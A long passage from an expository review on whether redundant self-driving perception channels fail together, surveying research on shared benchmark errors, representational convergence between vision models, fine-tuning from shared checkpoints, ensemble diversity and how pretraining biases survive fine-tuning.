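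Most of the supporting results disappeared as well. In June, all models had failed on 10 of 79 science questions without multiple-choice options. After Chen removed questions that made no sense without their options, each of the remaining 54 was answered correctly by at least one model. Across all the benchmarks, only one question remains that every model got wrong. It is one of 124 from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and reviewers judged it ambiguous.

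The proof still holds because it does not depend on the data. The June results did have a common cause, but it was in the grading rather than the models, and the statistics could not separate the two. Finding 0 joint failures out of 330 is still compatible with an all-wrong rate of up to about 0.9%, which is 90 times the joint rate of the strong pair in the driving example.

An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), encountered the same problem. It examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 language models chose the same answer, which was marked wrong. In six of them, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct.

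Driving data can go wrong in the same way. If 1 in 10,000 labelled pedestrians is really a figure on a poster, two channels that correctly ignore posters will appear to miss 1 in 10,000 together, which equals the whole joint failure rate of the strong pair. Joint failures are few enough for people to inspect one by one. They could sort them into errors by the model, by the grader and in the benchmark itself, as *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) does for physics tests. But inspecting only the apparent failures can only lower the count, because the test never records a failure if the annotators and both channels overlook the same person in dark clothes.

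### Failures that a test set rarely contains

With correct labels, a test can show which of two pairs is better in some cases. Among 100,000 pedestrians, the strong pair would jointly miss about 10 and the weaker pair with a correlation of 0.01 would miss about 20, which is usually enough to rank them. At a target of 1 joint miss in a million pedestrians, however, the developer again needs millions of pedestrians.

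*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes testing nearly independent sensing systems separately, which would reduce the data needed for a very demanding target from about a billion examples to about 100,000. But the calculation by Gottschalk and colleagues applies here too. A correlation of 0.01 limits the saving to a factor of about 100, so separate testing assumes the independence that measurement was supposed to establish.

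A large test set can still omit conditions that cause many joint failures. Ramé and colleagues found that models differed more on unfamiliar kinds of images than on familiar ones, but each model also tends to fail more often on the unfamiliar ones, so joint failures can still rise. Suppose that in an unusual kind of fog each channel misses 1 pedestrian in 10, while the error correlation falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Both channels then miss the same 1.45% of pedestrians in that fog. If 1 pedestrian in 100 appears in such fog and the test set contains none, the fog adds 145 joint misses per million pedestrians, more than the 100 that the test would measure for the strong pair.

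Searching for images with high network uncertainty may not help either. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted test images by the networks' combined uncertainty. For networks trained on separate data, the error correlation was about 0.25 among the most uncertain eighth of images and close to 1 among the most confident. When these networks were confident and wrong, they were nearly always wrong together. Mislabelled images would produce the same pattern, so some of these shared errors may not be real errors.

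Where test data are insufficient, ancestry is still evidence about what a larger test would find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same developer or the same base architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. In such cases, two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with a third expected from random choice. But nearly all pairs agreed more often than expected by chance. In Chen's June data, the average error correlation on a mix of benchmarks was 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different ones. These figures predate the audit, and grading errors may have inflated both. Even so, most of the correlation was present without a common provider.

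## The view that separately trained models converge anyway

One explanation for errors shared across providers is that capable models end up with similar features, whoever trains them. If so, a developer who buys a second backbone from another vendor pays twice for nearly the same features. If the same inputs are hard for every good backbone, the term that a shared backbone adds to Eckhardt and Lee's formula is close to zero. Sharing a backbone would then cause few additional joint failures, but only because two camera channels would often fail together whichever backbones they used.

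### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known argument for convergence is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). They claim that neural networks with different training objectives, data and even types of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the paper's analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a network trained on either is supposed to recover the same world behind them.

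Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training objective and training data. They grouped the models by their performance on a varied set of image tasks, then measured how similarly the models in each group represented a collection of photographs. Models in the stronger groups were more alike than models in the weaker ones. They also cite an older experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi, who used a small trained connection to join part of a network trained on ImageNet to part of one trained on photographs of places. The combined network still performed well.

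Huh and colleagues propose three causes of this convergence. Each task a network must perform rules out some sets of features, so few sets suit many tasks at once. Larger networks can represent more functions, so two large ones are more likely to reach the same best solution, while small ones stop at different points short of it. Training also favours simple solutions, more strongly in larger networks, which makes them less likely to compute the same output in needlessly different ways.

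They support this with a proof for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell which observations occur close together in time. With enough data, its features f for two observations a and b come to satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Apart from the constant, the right-hand side depends only on the world, so any two networks that reach this solution treat the same pairs of observations as similar. Extending the proof to different sensors requires that each observation keep all the information about the event behind it. A camera at night does not, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that lossy observations limit the argument.

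Commercial backbones are large and serve many tasks, so the proposed causes of convergence should apply to them. Huh and colleagues also expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their training data less and reproduce them more accurately. If two vendors both collect their images from the web, convergence could therefore give their backbones the same gaps. The argument for convergence is weaker for rare inputs, such as a person in a wheelchair on an unlit road, because they appear so seldom in training data that hardly any task constrains how a backbone represents them.

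### Comparing nearest neighbours

Huh and colleagues compare two backbones by checking which inputs have similar features in each. A feature-by-feature comparison would not work, because the tenth number in one backbone has no particular relation to the tenth in the other. For each input, they find the k nearest neighbours in each model's features and calculate the share that appears in both lists. The average of these shares is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which runs from 0 to 1.

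Suppose, for example, that two backbones each reduce an image to a single number, and take k = 2:

| Image | Backbone 1 | Backbone 2 | Nearest two, backbone 1 | Nearest two, backbone 2 | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pedestrian by day | 0 | 0 | B, C | C, B | 1 |
| B: pedestrian at dusk | 1 | 6 | A, C | D, E | 0 |
| C: cyclist | 3 | 2 | B, A | A, B | 1 |
| D: signpost | 7 | 7 | E, C | B, E | 0.5 |
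| E: tree | 9 | 9 | D, C | D, B | 0.5 |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. Each image has only four possible neighbours, so two random lists of two would share half their entries on average. In general, the chance score is k/(n − 1) for n inputs and lists of k neighbours. The score also ignores distances, so doubling every number in one column would not change it.

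The most important difference for a car is in row B, where backbone 2 groups the pedestrian at dusk with signposts and trees. That row would hardly affect the average in a test with thousands of other images.

Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pairs of photographs and captions from Wikipedia. Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01 with that many pairs and k = 10. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

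### Correcting for chance

Some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, traced this to the width and depth of the models. Wider models have more features per input, which raises the chance score on measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one model with how similar the same pair is in the other. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models allow more comparisons, so the best match scores higher by chance.

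Their correction repeatedly shuffles which caption belongs to which image and recalculates the score, including the search for the best layers. Let τ be the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. A raw score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.40 with τ = 0.25, for instance, becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, on the same kind of Wikipedia data. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86, which had looked like convergence, to 0.45, and the CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the paired representations became more alike in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs were. Gröger and colleagues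 therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which only local neighbourhood relationships converge.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the word "local". It points out that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, since its local measure used only which inputs are related, while its global measures also used distances. To compare models globally without comparing distances, the researchers linked all the inputs into one tree per model, with the smallest possible total length, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. This agreement also survived the correction for chance and generally grew with the models' ability. Agreement weakened at both the local and global scales when the distances had to match as well.

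*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes a statistical model to explain why separately trained models converge. In this account, every object has a short list of attributes that is the same for all trained models. Each trained model gives the attributes its own weights and directions and adds some noise. Objects that share many attributes then end up close together in any good model, though the exact distances vary.

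The model also predicts more noise for things that are rare in training. Bangachev and colleagues tested this on English and found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones. Their results suggest that noise is proportional to one over the square root of frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the noise. If the same holds for images, two vendors' backbones would differ most on unusual road users. That could make their errors less alike, but both backbones would also be less reliable on those inputs.

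### From a thousand images to fifteen million

With 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%. A photograph of a red hatchback may have other vehicles as neighbours in both models because the collection contains no other red hatchback. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the image–text comparison with up to 15 million candidate neighbours. Agreement on the ten nearest fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and agreement on the single nearest fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When they instead compared the nearest 1% at every collection size, agreement stayed stable. They concluded that image and text models agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

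Two camera backbones are more alike than an image model and a text model, so comparisons between vision models are more relevant to choosing vendors. Koepke and colleagues included some as a check on their method. As the collection grew to a million images, agreement between vision models fell by half at most, whereas image–text agreement on the nearest neighbour fell about fiftyfold. The researchers also compared how different vision models ranked the distances between all pairs of images. The rank correlation was about 0.95 for models of the same family and about 0.82 for DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, so agreement between vision models is not confined to local neighbourhoods. But both DINO models come from Meta, so the 0.82 does not show how closely models from unrelated vendors agree.

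Agreement is weaker on fine detail. On a set of ImageNet photographs with twenty images per category, pairs of vision models scored between 0.73 and 0.82 for agreement on nearest neighbours. With one image per category, so that a model's list of neighbours could not be filled with members of the same category, the scores were between 0.48 and 0.68. Even a small and a large version of DINOv2 had the same single nearest neighbour for fewer than half of the Wikipedia images. Such details can cause a system to miss a pedestrian, for example if its backbone places a dim figure closer to posts than to other people.

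### Networks that are alike before training

A similarity score between trained networks also needs to be compared with the score for untrained versions of the same networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, with two larger models as a further check. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between versions with random weights. Nearest-neighbour agreement also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435. For these models, learning made the features less alike, and their common design accounted for much of the similarity. The study did not test vision models, but a high score between two vendors' backbones would mean little without the same comparison.

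They also found that pairs of models were more similar on problems where their answers differed (average CKA 0.951) than where they agreed (0.906). Similarity was highest, at 0.959, where both were wrong. These raw scores come from groups of problems that vary in size, and smaller groups raise CKA by chance, so the differences may be partly artificial.

The similarity depended strongly on the layer. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer whose features predicted, better than chance, whether the answer would be correct. The average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models processed the questions in similar ways, then diverged as they produced an answer. For perception, the nearest equivalent would be two similar backbones with different heads. Usama and Chang advise choosing models for an ensemble by differences in their outputs instead of their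 features.

### A ResNet that stayed apart

Architecture, meaning how a network's layers are built and connected, may matter more than vendor. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, froze the weights of seven pretrained vision backbones. Six were transformers, the design behind most recent large models, and one was a ResNet, an older design that applies small filters across the image. The team trained a predictor network on top of each backbone to forecast how a simulated scene will change after an action. They compared these predictors' features with those of a reference predictor built on the smallest DINOv2 model, in five simulated tasks.

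The predictors on transformer backbones generally became more like the reference during training, while the one on the ResNet remained the least similar in every task. The backbones were frozen, so the convergence happened in the networks trained on top of them. All the predictors had the same design and goal, and two channels trained for the same driving task might as well. Channels could therefore grow more alike during training even if their developers chose different backbones.

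The maze task suggests that the ResNet's features differed because of its architecture rather than because it was a weak model, though only one small ResNet was tested. Its predictor succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the predictors on the three larger DINOv2 models, but its features were still the least similar. Weakness could explain the difference in the object-pushing task, where its predictor succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the reference, because Huh and colleagues would expect a weak model to differ from strong ones. A developer might gain more variety from a different architecture than from another vendor's transformer, though the loss of accuracy could cancel the benefit.

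Li and colleagues also tested whether parts of similar predictors were interchangeable. They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small adapters in between. In a task with a wall to get around, the DINOv2 predictor succeeded 90% of the time and the SigLIP predictor 86%. Joining the front of the DINOv2 predictor to the back of the SigLIP predictor gave 62%. With the front of a predictor built on MAE, another transformer backbone, success fell to 2% when the back came from DINOv2 and 0% when it came from SigLIP. Li and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the MAE predictor's weaker planning in this task. Even among transformers, increasingly similar neighbourhoods did not guarantee that one network's features could replace another's.

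### Why similar features need not mean the same errors

A perception channel's errors depend on its head and decision threshold as well as its backbone. Suppose two channels have the same features and both give a dim figure a score of 0.45 for "pedestrian". The figure is detected with a threshold of 0.4 but missed with a threshold of 0.5. Heads trained on different annotations can also lead one channel to detect a figure that the other misses. However, no threshold helps if the features are identical for the figure and an empty verge, and a lower threshold causes more false alarms.

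Averaging hides the inputs that determine whether both channels fail together. Suppose two backbones agree completely on the neighbours of 99.9% of pedestrians and not at all on the remaining 0.1%, which gives them a score of 0.999. If each channel misses 1 pedestrian in 2,000, all the misses could fall within that 0.1%. The channels might then never miss the same person, or they might miss exactly the same people for different reasons, and the score would be the same.

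Usama and Chang tested more directly whether similar features carry the same information about errors. They trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's features whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. The models' features shared some information about correctness, but too little for a classifier trained on one model to predict another's errors reliably.

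### Why different features need not mean different errors

A low similarity score does not show that two channels are independent either. Let w be the weights of a simple head, so that its output for input x is w · f(x). Now give a second backbone the features Af(x), where A is any invertible matrix, and give its head the weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. The second output is

(Aᵀ)⁻¹w · Af(x) = w · f(x),

which is the same for every input. The two channels make exactly the same errors, however different their features look.

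For example, suppose three images have the features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The nearest neighbour of the first image is the second. If another backbone makes the first feature ten times as large, giving (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbour becomes the third. A head that divides the first feature by ten undoes the change. Usama and Chang cite a proof by Braun and colleagues (2025) that feature similarity and output similarity can be entirely unrelated in deep linear networks, a simplified kind that theorists use.

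Real backbones are unlikely to be exact transformations of each other, but they can lose the same information. If two vendors' models both shrink a camera image from 1,920 pixels across to 224, a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide becomes about 1.4 pixels wide in each. Both models may then miss the pedestrian, even if they represent everything else differently.

Philosophers have raised a related objection to the Platonic hypothesis. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures cannot solve the "disjunction problem" of telling whether an internal state represents one thing or a broader class. Two backbones could be highly similar whether they both represent "pedestrian" or both represent "pedestrian or upright post". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' features align but argues that this gives no good reason to infer a shared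 model of reality. In a car, two channels that both represent the broader class may both mistake a pedestrian for a post.

### What a second vendor could still add

If only neighbourhoods converge, the case against vendor diversity weakens but does not disappear. A head trained on labelled examples tends to treat a new image like the examples closest to it. If both vendors' backbones place a pedestrian at dusk among signposts, heads trained on similar labels will probably both miss the pedestrian, even if every distance differs between the backbones. Convergence of neighbourhoods should therefore worry a safety engineer more than convergence of any other part of the features.

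Differences in distance still leave some room for different errors. One backbone may place the pedestrian just inside the region that its head classifies as people, and the other just outside. The vision models in Koepke and colleagues' finest comparison also disagreed on roughly a third to a half of the nearest neighbours. A second vendor may therefore still add some protection. But none of these studies measured how many pedestrians or other objects two vendors' backbones would both miss, and a similarity score cannot be converted into an error correlation. To measure that correlation, a developer would have to run both channels on the same inputs and count their joint failures, as researchers have done for models from different developers.

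The image–text results suggest that models can differ more when they take different kinds of input than when they come from different vendors. But captions are a poor substitute for radar, and Koepke and colleagues did not test radar or lidar. Huh and colleagues themselves say that models with access to fundamentally different information cannot converge to the same representation.

They also limit their hypothesis to systems that must perform well at many tasks. A special-purpose system, such as a vehicle that follows lanes on a highway, might not converge. Consistent with this, they found that vision models trained with captions were less aligned with language models after fine-tuning on ImageNet categories. A vendor's general backbone may therefore resemble competitors' backbones more closely than its finished driving channel resembles theirs, depending on how much fine-tuning changes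 the model.

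## How alike two models remain after fine-tuning from one checkpoint

Two copies of a checkpoint, fine-tuned separately, usually end up close to each other and to the original model, even when fine-tuning can change all their weights. They also make many of the same mistakes. But on most tasks researchers have tested, models from separately pretrained checkpoints share nearly as many mistakes. Almost all of this evidence comes from classifying still images, and none comes from driving systems.

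### Averaging the weights of two models

A network with 25 million weights corresponds to a point in a space with 25 million dimensions. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the height at each point, and training moves the network downhill into a low region called a basin.

To test whether two trained networks of the same design lie in one basin, average each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other and measure how accurate the blended network is. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, compare the blend with the two originals. If λ is the first network's share of the blend, they calculate

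accuracy of the blend − [λ · accuracy of network 1 + (1 − λ) · accuracy of network 2]

for values of λ between 0 and 1. If the result never falls far below zero, the networks are "linearly mode-connected" and lie in the same basin. A large fall is a barrier between them.

Barriers can arise even between networks that behave identically. The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden units can compute relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x for every input. A second network with the same two units in the opposite order also computes x. But each weight in one network is the negative of the weight in the same position in the other, so the network halfway between them has only zero weights and outputs 0 for every input. The two original networks would make the same errors, so a barrier is not evidence that two networks' errors are independent.

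Some researchers suspect that most barriers between separately trained networks arise because the networks' units are ordered differently. Lion and colleagues tried to reorder the units of five networks so that all five would share a basin, but large barriers remained.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, applied the averaging test to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fully fine-tuned on 50,000 images from each of four collections: photographs, clip art, quick drawings and chest X-rays. They found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, and some blends did slightly better than either original. Networks trained from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when both started from the same random weights. In these experiments, a shared starting point kept two networks in one basin only when it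 was pretrained.

Fine-tuning results are less uniform on language tasks. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that fine-tuning one pretrained language model can lead to a few basins instead of one. Networks in the same basin tended to generalise to unfamiliar text in similar ways.

### Distances between weights and features

Neyshabur and colleagues also measured how far apart the networks' weights were, as the square root of the sum of squared differences:

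| Images used for the new task | Two networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint | A fine-tuned network and the checkpoint | Two networks trained from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 165 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 157 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 195 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 237 | 255 |

If two networks each move a distance d from the checkpoint in unrelated directions, they end up √2·d apart, or about 1.4d. In all four rows the distance between them is smaller than that, so both networks moved partly in the same direction. Training on the same data kept them closer than the shared checkpoint alone would have. Two channels fine-tuned on different data might end up further apart.

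The features of the fine-tuned pairs were also more alike than those of pairs trained from random weights, especially in early layers. On chest X-rays, the fine-tuned pairs had a CKA score of 0.82 after the first group of layers but 0.16 after the last. The pairs trained from random weights scored below 0.05 throughout. The head uses the output of the last group, so the fine-tuned pairs differed most in the features that most directly determine a channel's decisions.

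### Shared mistakes

Neyshabur and colleagues report counts for clip art that let us compare the models' errors directly. We calculated the correlations below from those counts and the reported accuracies, which imply a test set of about 14,700 pictures.

| Pair of networks | Errors by each network | Errors in common | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fine-tuned from one checkpoint | 3,784 and 3,749 | 3,165 | 0.79 |
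| Both trained from random weights | 6,146 and 6,203 | 5,359 | 0.77 |
| One of each | 3,784 and 6,203 | 3,263 | 0.52 |

On this task, the errors of two networks fine-tuned from a common checkpoint were hardly more similar than those of two networks that shared no pretraining. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that fine-tuned pairs had fewer mistakes that only one network made, 1,203 compared with 1,631. But fine-tuned networks make fewer mistakes of every kind, and as a proportion of each network's own mistakes, the unshared ones were more common in the fine-tuned pairs, at about 16% compared with 13%.

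The X-ray results are easier to interpret because pretraining raised accuracy by less than three percentage points on each of the five diagnoses. In total across the five diagnoses, the fine-tuned pair made about 13,100 unshared mistakes and the pair trained from random weights made about 16,200, while the number of shared mistakes was similar. Among cases that at least one network in the pair got wrong, both networks were wrong in 66% for the fine-tuned pair and 60% for the other pair.

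The last row of the table shows a trade-off between independence and accuracy. The network trained from random weights made 65% more errors than the second fine-tuned network, but its errors were less like those of the first fine-tuned network. These effects almost cancelled out, so pairing either network with the first gave nearly the same joint failure rate.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of a shared checkpoint, because the networks trained from random weights also lacked the benefits of pretraining. A developer who wants more independence would normally start from a different pretrained checkpoint rather than train from random weights.

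### One checkpoint compared with several

In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of ensemble built from five ResNet-50 checkpoints, which were pretrained on ImageNet with the same settings but from different random weights. One kind combined five networks fine-tuned from a single checkpoint, and the other combined one network fine-tuned from each of the five. The individual networks were equally accurate in both cases.

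With checkpoints pretrained on labelled images, using only one lowered the ensemble's accuracy by 0.17 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy fell by 1.17 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and by 2.42 points on SUN-397, a collection of scenes. With checkpoints pretrained without labels, the drops were 0.17, 0.77 and 1.27 points, respectively.

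These losses don't give the joint failure rate, but the study also reports how often two networks gave different answers. On CIFAR-100, each network pretrained with labels was wrong on 15.5% of images. Two networks from one checkpoint disagreed on about 9.4% of images, and two from different checkpoints on about 12.8%. The networks must disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. If p is the error rate of each network, D the rate of disagreement and J the joint failure rate, then

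D ≥ 2(p − J), and therefore J ≥ p − D/2.

Two networks from the same checkpoint thus failed together on at least 10.9% of images, and two from different checkpoints on at least 9.1%. If their failures had been independent, the rate would have been 2.4%. Most of the excess was present without a shared checkpoint, and sharing one raised the minimum by about a fifth. For checkpoints pretrained without labels, the minimum rose by about an eighth, from 8.4% to 9.4%. The true increases are probably smaller, because two networks can give different wrong answers, and this is likely to be more common when they come from different checkpoints.

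The difference between the two rates roughly measures the term that a shared backbone adds to Eckhardt and Lee's formula. But the five checkpoints differed only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. A checkpoint from another vendor, with a different design and different training images, might share fewer errors. The networks also failed far more often than 1 time in 1,000, so the results mostly concern ordinarily difficult images and may not hold for rare failures.

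How much a shared checkpoint reduces disagreement between networks depends on the task. On a set of chest X-rays, networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint disagreed almost as often as networks from different ones, and the two types of ensemble performed about equally well. Each network was wrong on nearly half the X-rays, so images that were hard for every network, or had doubtful labels, may have hidden any effect of the checkpoint. On CIFAR-100 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, networks from one checkpoint still disagreed less than networks from different ones.

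Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, found a similarly modest advantage when there was little data for the new task. They used 19 image tasks with only 1,000 training images each, and upstream models that Google had pretrained on about 300 million images:

| Models used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 70.6% |
| Ensemble from one upstream model, fine-tuned with data in different random orders | 74.9% |
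| Ensemble from one upstream model, fine-tuned with different settings | 75.6% |
| Ensemble from a pool of 15 separately pretrained upstream models | 76.5% |

An ensemble of models fine-tuned from a single upstream model gained 5.0 points over one fine-tuned model, compared with 5.9 points for an ensemble fine-tuned from separate upstream models.

Mustafa and colleagues also built ensembles of "experts", which reached 76.4%. On versions of ImageNet with altered or unusual images, expert ensembles were on average 2.2 points more accurate than ensembles fine-tuned from one upstream model with different settings. However, the team made most of the experts by briefly training a general model further on different parts of its pretraining data, not by pretraining each one separately. These experts still gained something from their different training even though they started from the same model,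 as did the networks that Ramé and colleagues trained on other image collections first.

### Ensembles inside one basin

In practice, a shared basin limits how different two networks are, but the limit may not be absolute. Lion and colleagues asked how accurate an ensemble could be if all its members stayed in one basin. They trained small networks without pretraining and compared several ways of building an ensemble of five.

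For the simplest comparison, they trained one network for part of the usual time, made five copies and continued training each copy with the data in a different order. The copies stayed in one basin. In another version, each copy also learned by distillation to reproduce the outputs of a different teacher, and the teachers came from separate basins. The results for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, were:

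| Ensemble of five | Basins | Average accuracy of members | Accuracy of ensemble | Gain from combining, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained | Several | 55.4% | 62.9% | 7.5 |
| Copies of a partly trained network | One | 55.8% | 59.8% | 4.0 |
| Such copies, with distillation | One | 58.7% | 62.6% | 3.9 |
| Separately trained, with distillation | Several | 58.7% | 63.3% | 4.6 |

The distilled copies came within about 0.2 points of the separately trained networks. Lion and colleagues concluded that networks in a single basin can, in principle, differ enough to match the accuracy of an ordinary ensemble.

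The last column is less encouraging for redundancy. Distillation made each copy about three points more accurate but did not increase the gain from combining them. The ensemble nearly caught up because its members were more accurate, and there is no sign that their errors became less alike. By the team's separate measure, members' predictions also differed less as the networks became more closely connected.

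The near match was also specific to ResNets. Small vision transformers built in the same way reached 42.3%, compared with 44.1% for separately trained ones. Since the method needs teachers from other basins, a developer would still have to obtain a second pretrained model. Lion and colleagues left out pretrained transformers because results for such models depend heavily on whether the networks share a pretrained start.

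### Frozen backbones, light fine-tuning and heavy fine-tuning

Two channels that share a frozen backbone and each train a single linear layer as a head cannot end up in separate basins, because the usual classification loss is convex in that layer's weights. The loss at any weighted average of the two heads is therefore no higher than the same weighted average of their losses. If both heads train on the same data for long enough, they approach the same minimum loss and make nearly the same errors. Only different annotations or tasks would lead to clearly different heads.

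Some recent ensembles change only slightly more than this. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) keeps a DINO or DINOv2 backbone frozen and trains a small set of extra parameters and a head for each member.

When the whole network can change, how alike two models remain depends heavily on how much they are trained after the common starting point. Sadrtdinov and colleagues fine-tuned one network normally, then continued training copies of it. The lightest version used a quarter of the normal learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the heaviest used four times the normal rate for four times as long. The table compares these networks with normally fine-tuned ones on CIFAR-100, all from checkpoints pretrained without labels. The last column uses the same calculation as before, assuming the networks in each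 pair are equally accurate.

| Pair of networks | Each network wrong | Networks disagree | Both wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light extra training after a common fine-tuning | 14.1% | 5.5% | 11.3% |
| Separate fine-tuning from one checkpoint | 14.0% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Heavy extra training after a common fine-tuning | 16.4% | 13.5% | 9.6% |
| Fine-tuning from different checkpoints | 14.0% | 11.3% | 8.4% |

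After heavy training, the networks disagreed more than networks from different checkpoints did, but they also made more errors. The minimum joint failure rate was no lower than with normal fine-tuning. Sadrtdinov and colleagues explain that networks that move far from the checkpoint fit the new training images too closely and lose the benefits of pretraining.

A carmaker with millions of labelled images could train for much longer without this problem. Whether the checkpoint's influence would then fade is unknown, though long training alone does not seem to be enough. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned networks for 200 passes through 50,000 X-rays and still found no barrier between them. Sadrtdinov and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger model on ImageNet: CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on images and captions from the web. The researchers left out the comparison with several checkpoints because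 pretraining more models of that kind would have cost too much.

Fine-tuning on different kinds of images did not separate the networks either. Neyshabur and colleagues averaged the weights of a network fine-tuned on clip art with those of one fine-tuned on photographs. They found no barrier, and some of the blends were more accurate than either original. But both networks sorted pictures into the same 345 categories, whereas two driving channels with different tasks may have entirely different heads. In that case only their backbones could be averaged, so the averaging test would not apply to the complete channels.

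No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared models fine-tuned from one checkpoint with models fine-tuned from several on current vision backbones, at least for image classification. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) tested six models of different designs, including one built on DINOv2, but no pairs from the same checkpoint. All six misclassified the same 52 of 1,600 brain scans, and the best way of combining them still got 68 wrong. Separate checkpoints thus gave little protection against shared errors on this task, but the results don't show whether a shared checkpoint would have increased the overlap.

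## Which biases survive fine-tuning

A bias here is a dependence on something irrelevant to the task, as when a model mistakes a cat for a dog because a person is in the picture. To test whether a bias survives fine-tuning, researchers can confirm that the pretrained model has it and then check whether the fine-tuned model still does. This is more direct than counting the mistakes that two models share, which does not show which mistakes came from the pretrained model. Whether a bias survives depends largely on whether the fine-tuning data contain examples that contradict it and on how many of the weights can change.

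### Directions that the new data do not cover

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain inheritance with a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability with a function σ. For an image x with label y (1 for a pedestrian, 0 for none), each step of fine-tuning changes the weights w by a multiple of

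(σ(w · x) − y) · x.

The part in brackets is a single number, so each change is a multiple of the image. After any number of steps, the total change is a weighted sum of the fine-tuning images, which means it lies in their span. If a cue is at right angles to this span, fine-tuning doesn't change how much the classifier depends on it.

Suppose a classifier has three inputs, which measure upright shapes, wheels and yellow squares, with upstream weights of 2, −1 and −4. The upstream model has wrongly learned that a yellow square is evidence against a pedestrian. No fine-tuning image contains a yellow square, so the third input is always 0. For an ordinary pedestrian, x = (1, 0, 0), the initial probability is σ(2), or about 0.88. One training step on this image at a learning rate of 1 raises the first weight to about 2.12, but the third stays at −4 however many such images follow. After that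 step, the classifier gives an ordinary pedestrian a probability of 89%, but a pedestrian with a yellow square only 13%.

Salman and colleagues assume fewer fine-tuning images than input values, so the images cannot span every direction in the input space. This is common for raw pixels, since a colour image 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers. Most real cues lie partly within the span, and fine-tuning can change how the model responds to that part. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also gradually reduces an inherited dependence. In a deep network, changing the response to one cue can also affect the response to others. The linear example therefore explains why a bias can survive, but does not show how much of it will.

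### Biases that researchers planted or amplified

In their first experiment on real images, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, which make up 118 of its 1,000 categories, and left the labels unchanged. The square served as a bias the researchers could control, though an attacker could also plant such a mark deliberately. They trained a ResNet-18 on this dataset, then adapted it to other image tasks whose training pictures had no squares. They measured the share of correctly classified test images that the model misclassified after they added the square. Because a square can also cause errors by hiding part of an object, they compared each model with one pretrained on unaltered ImageNet.

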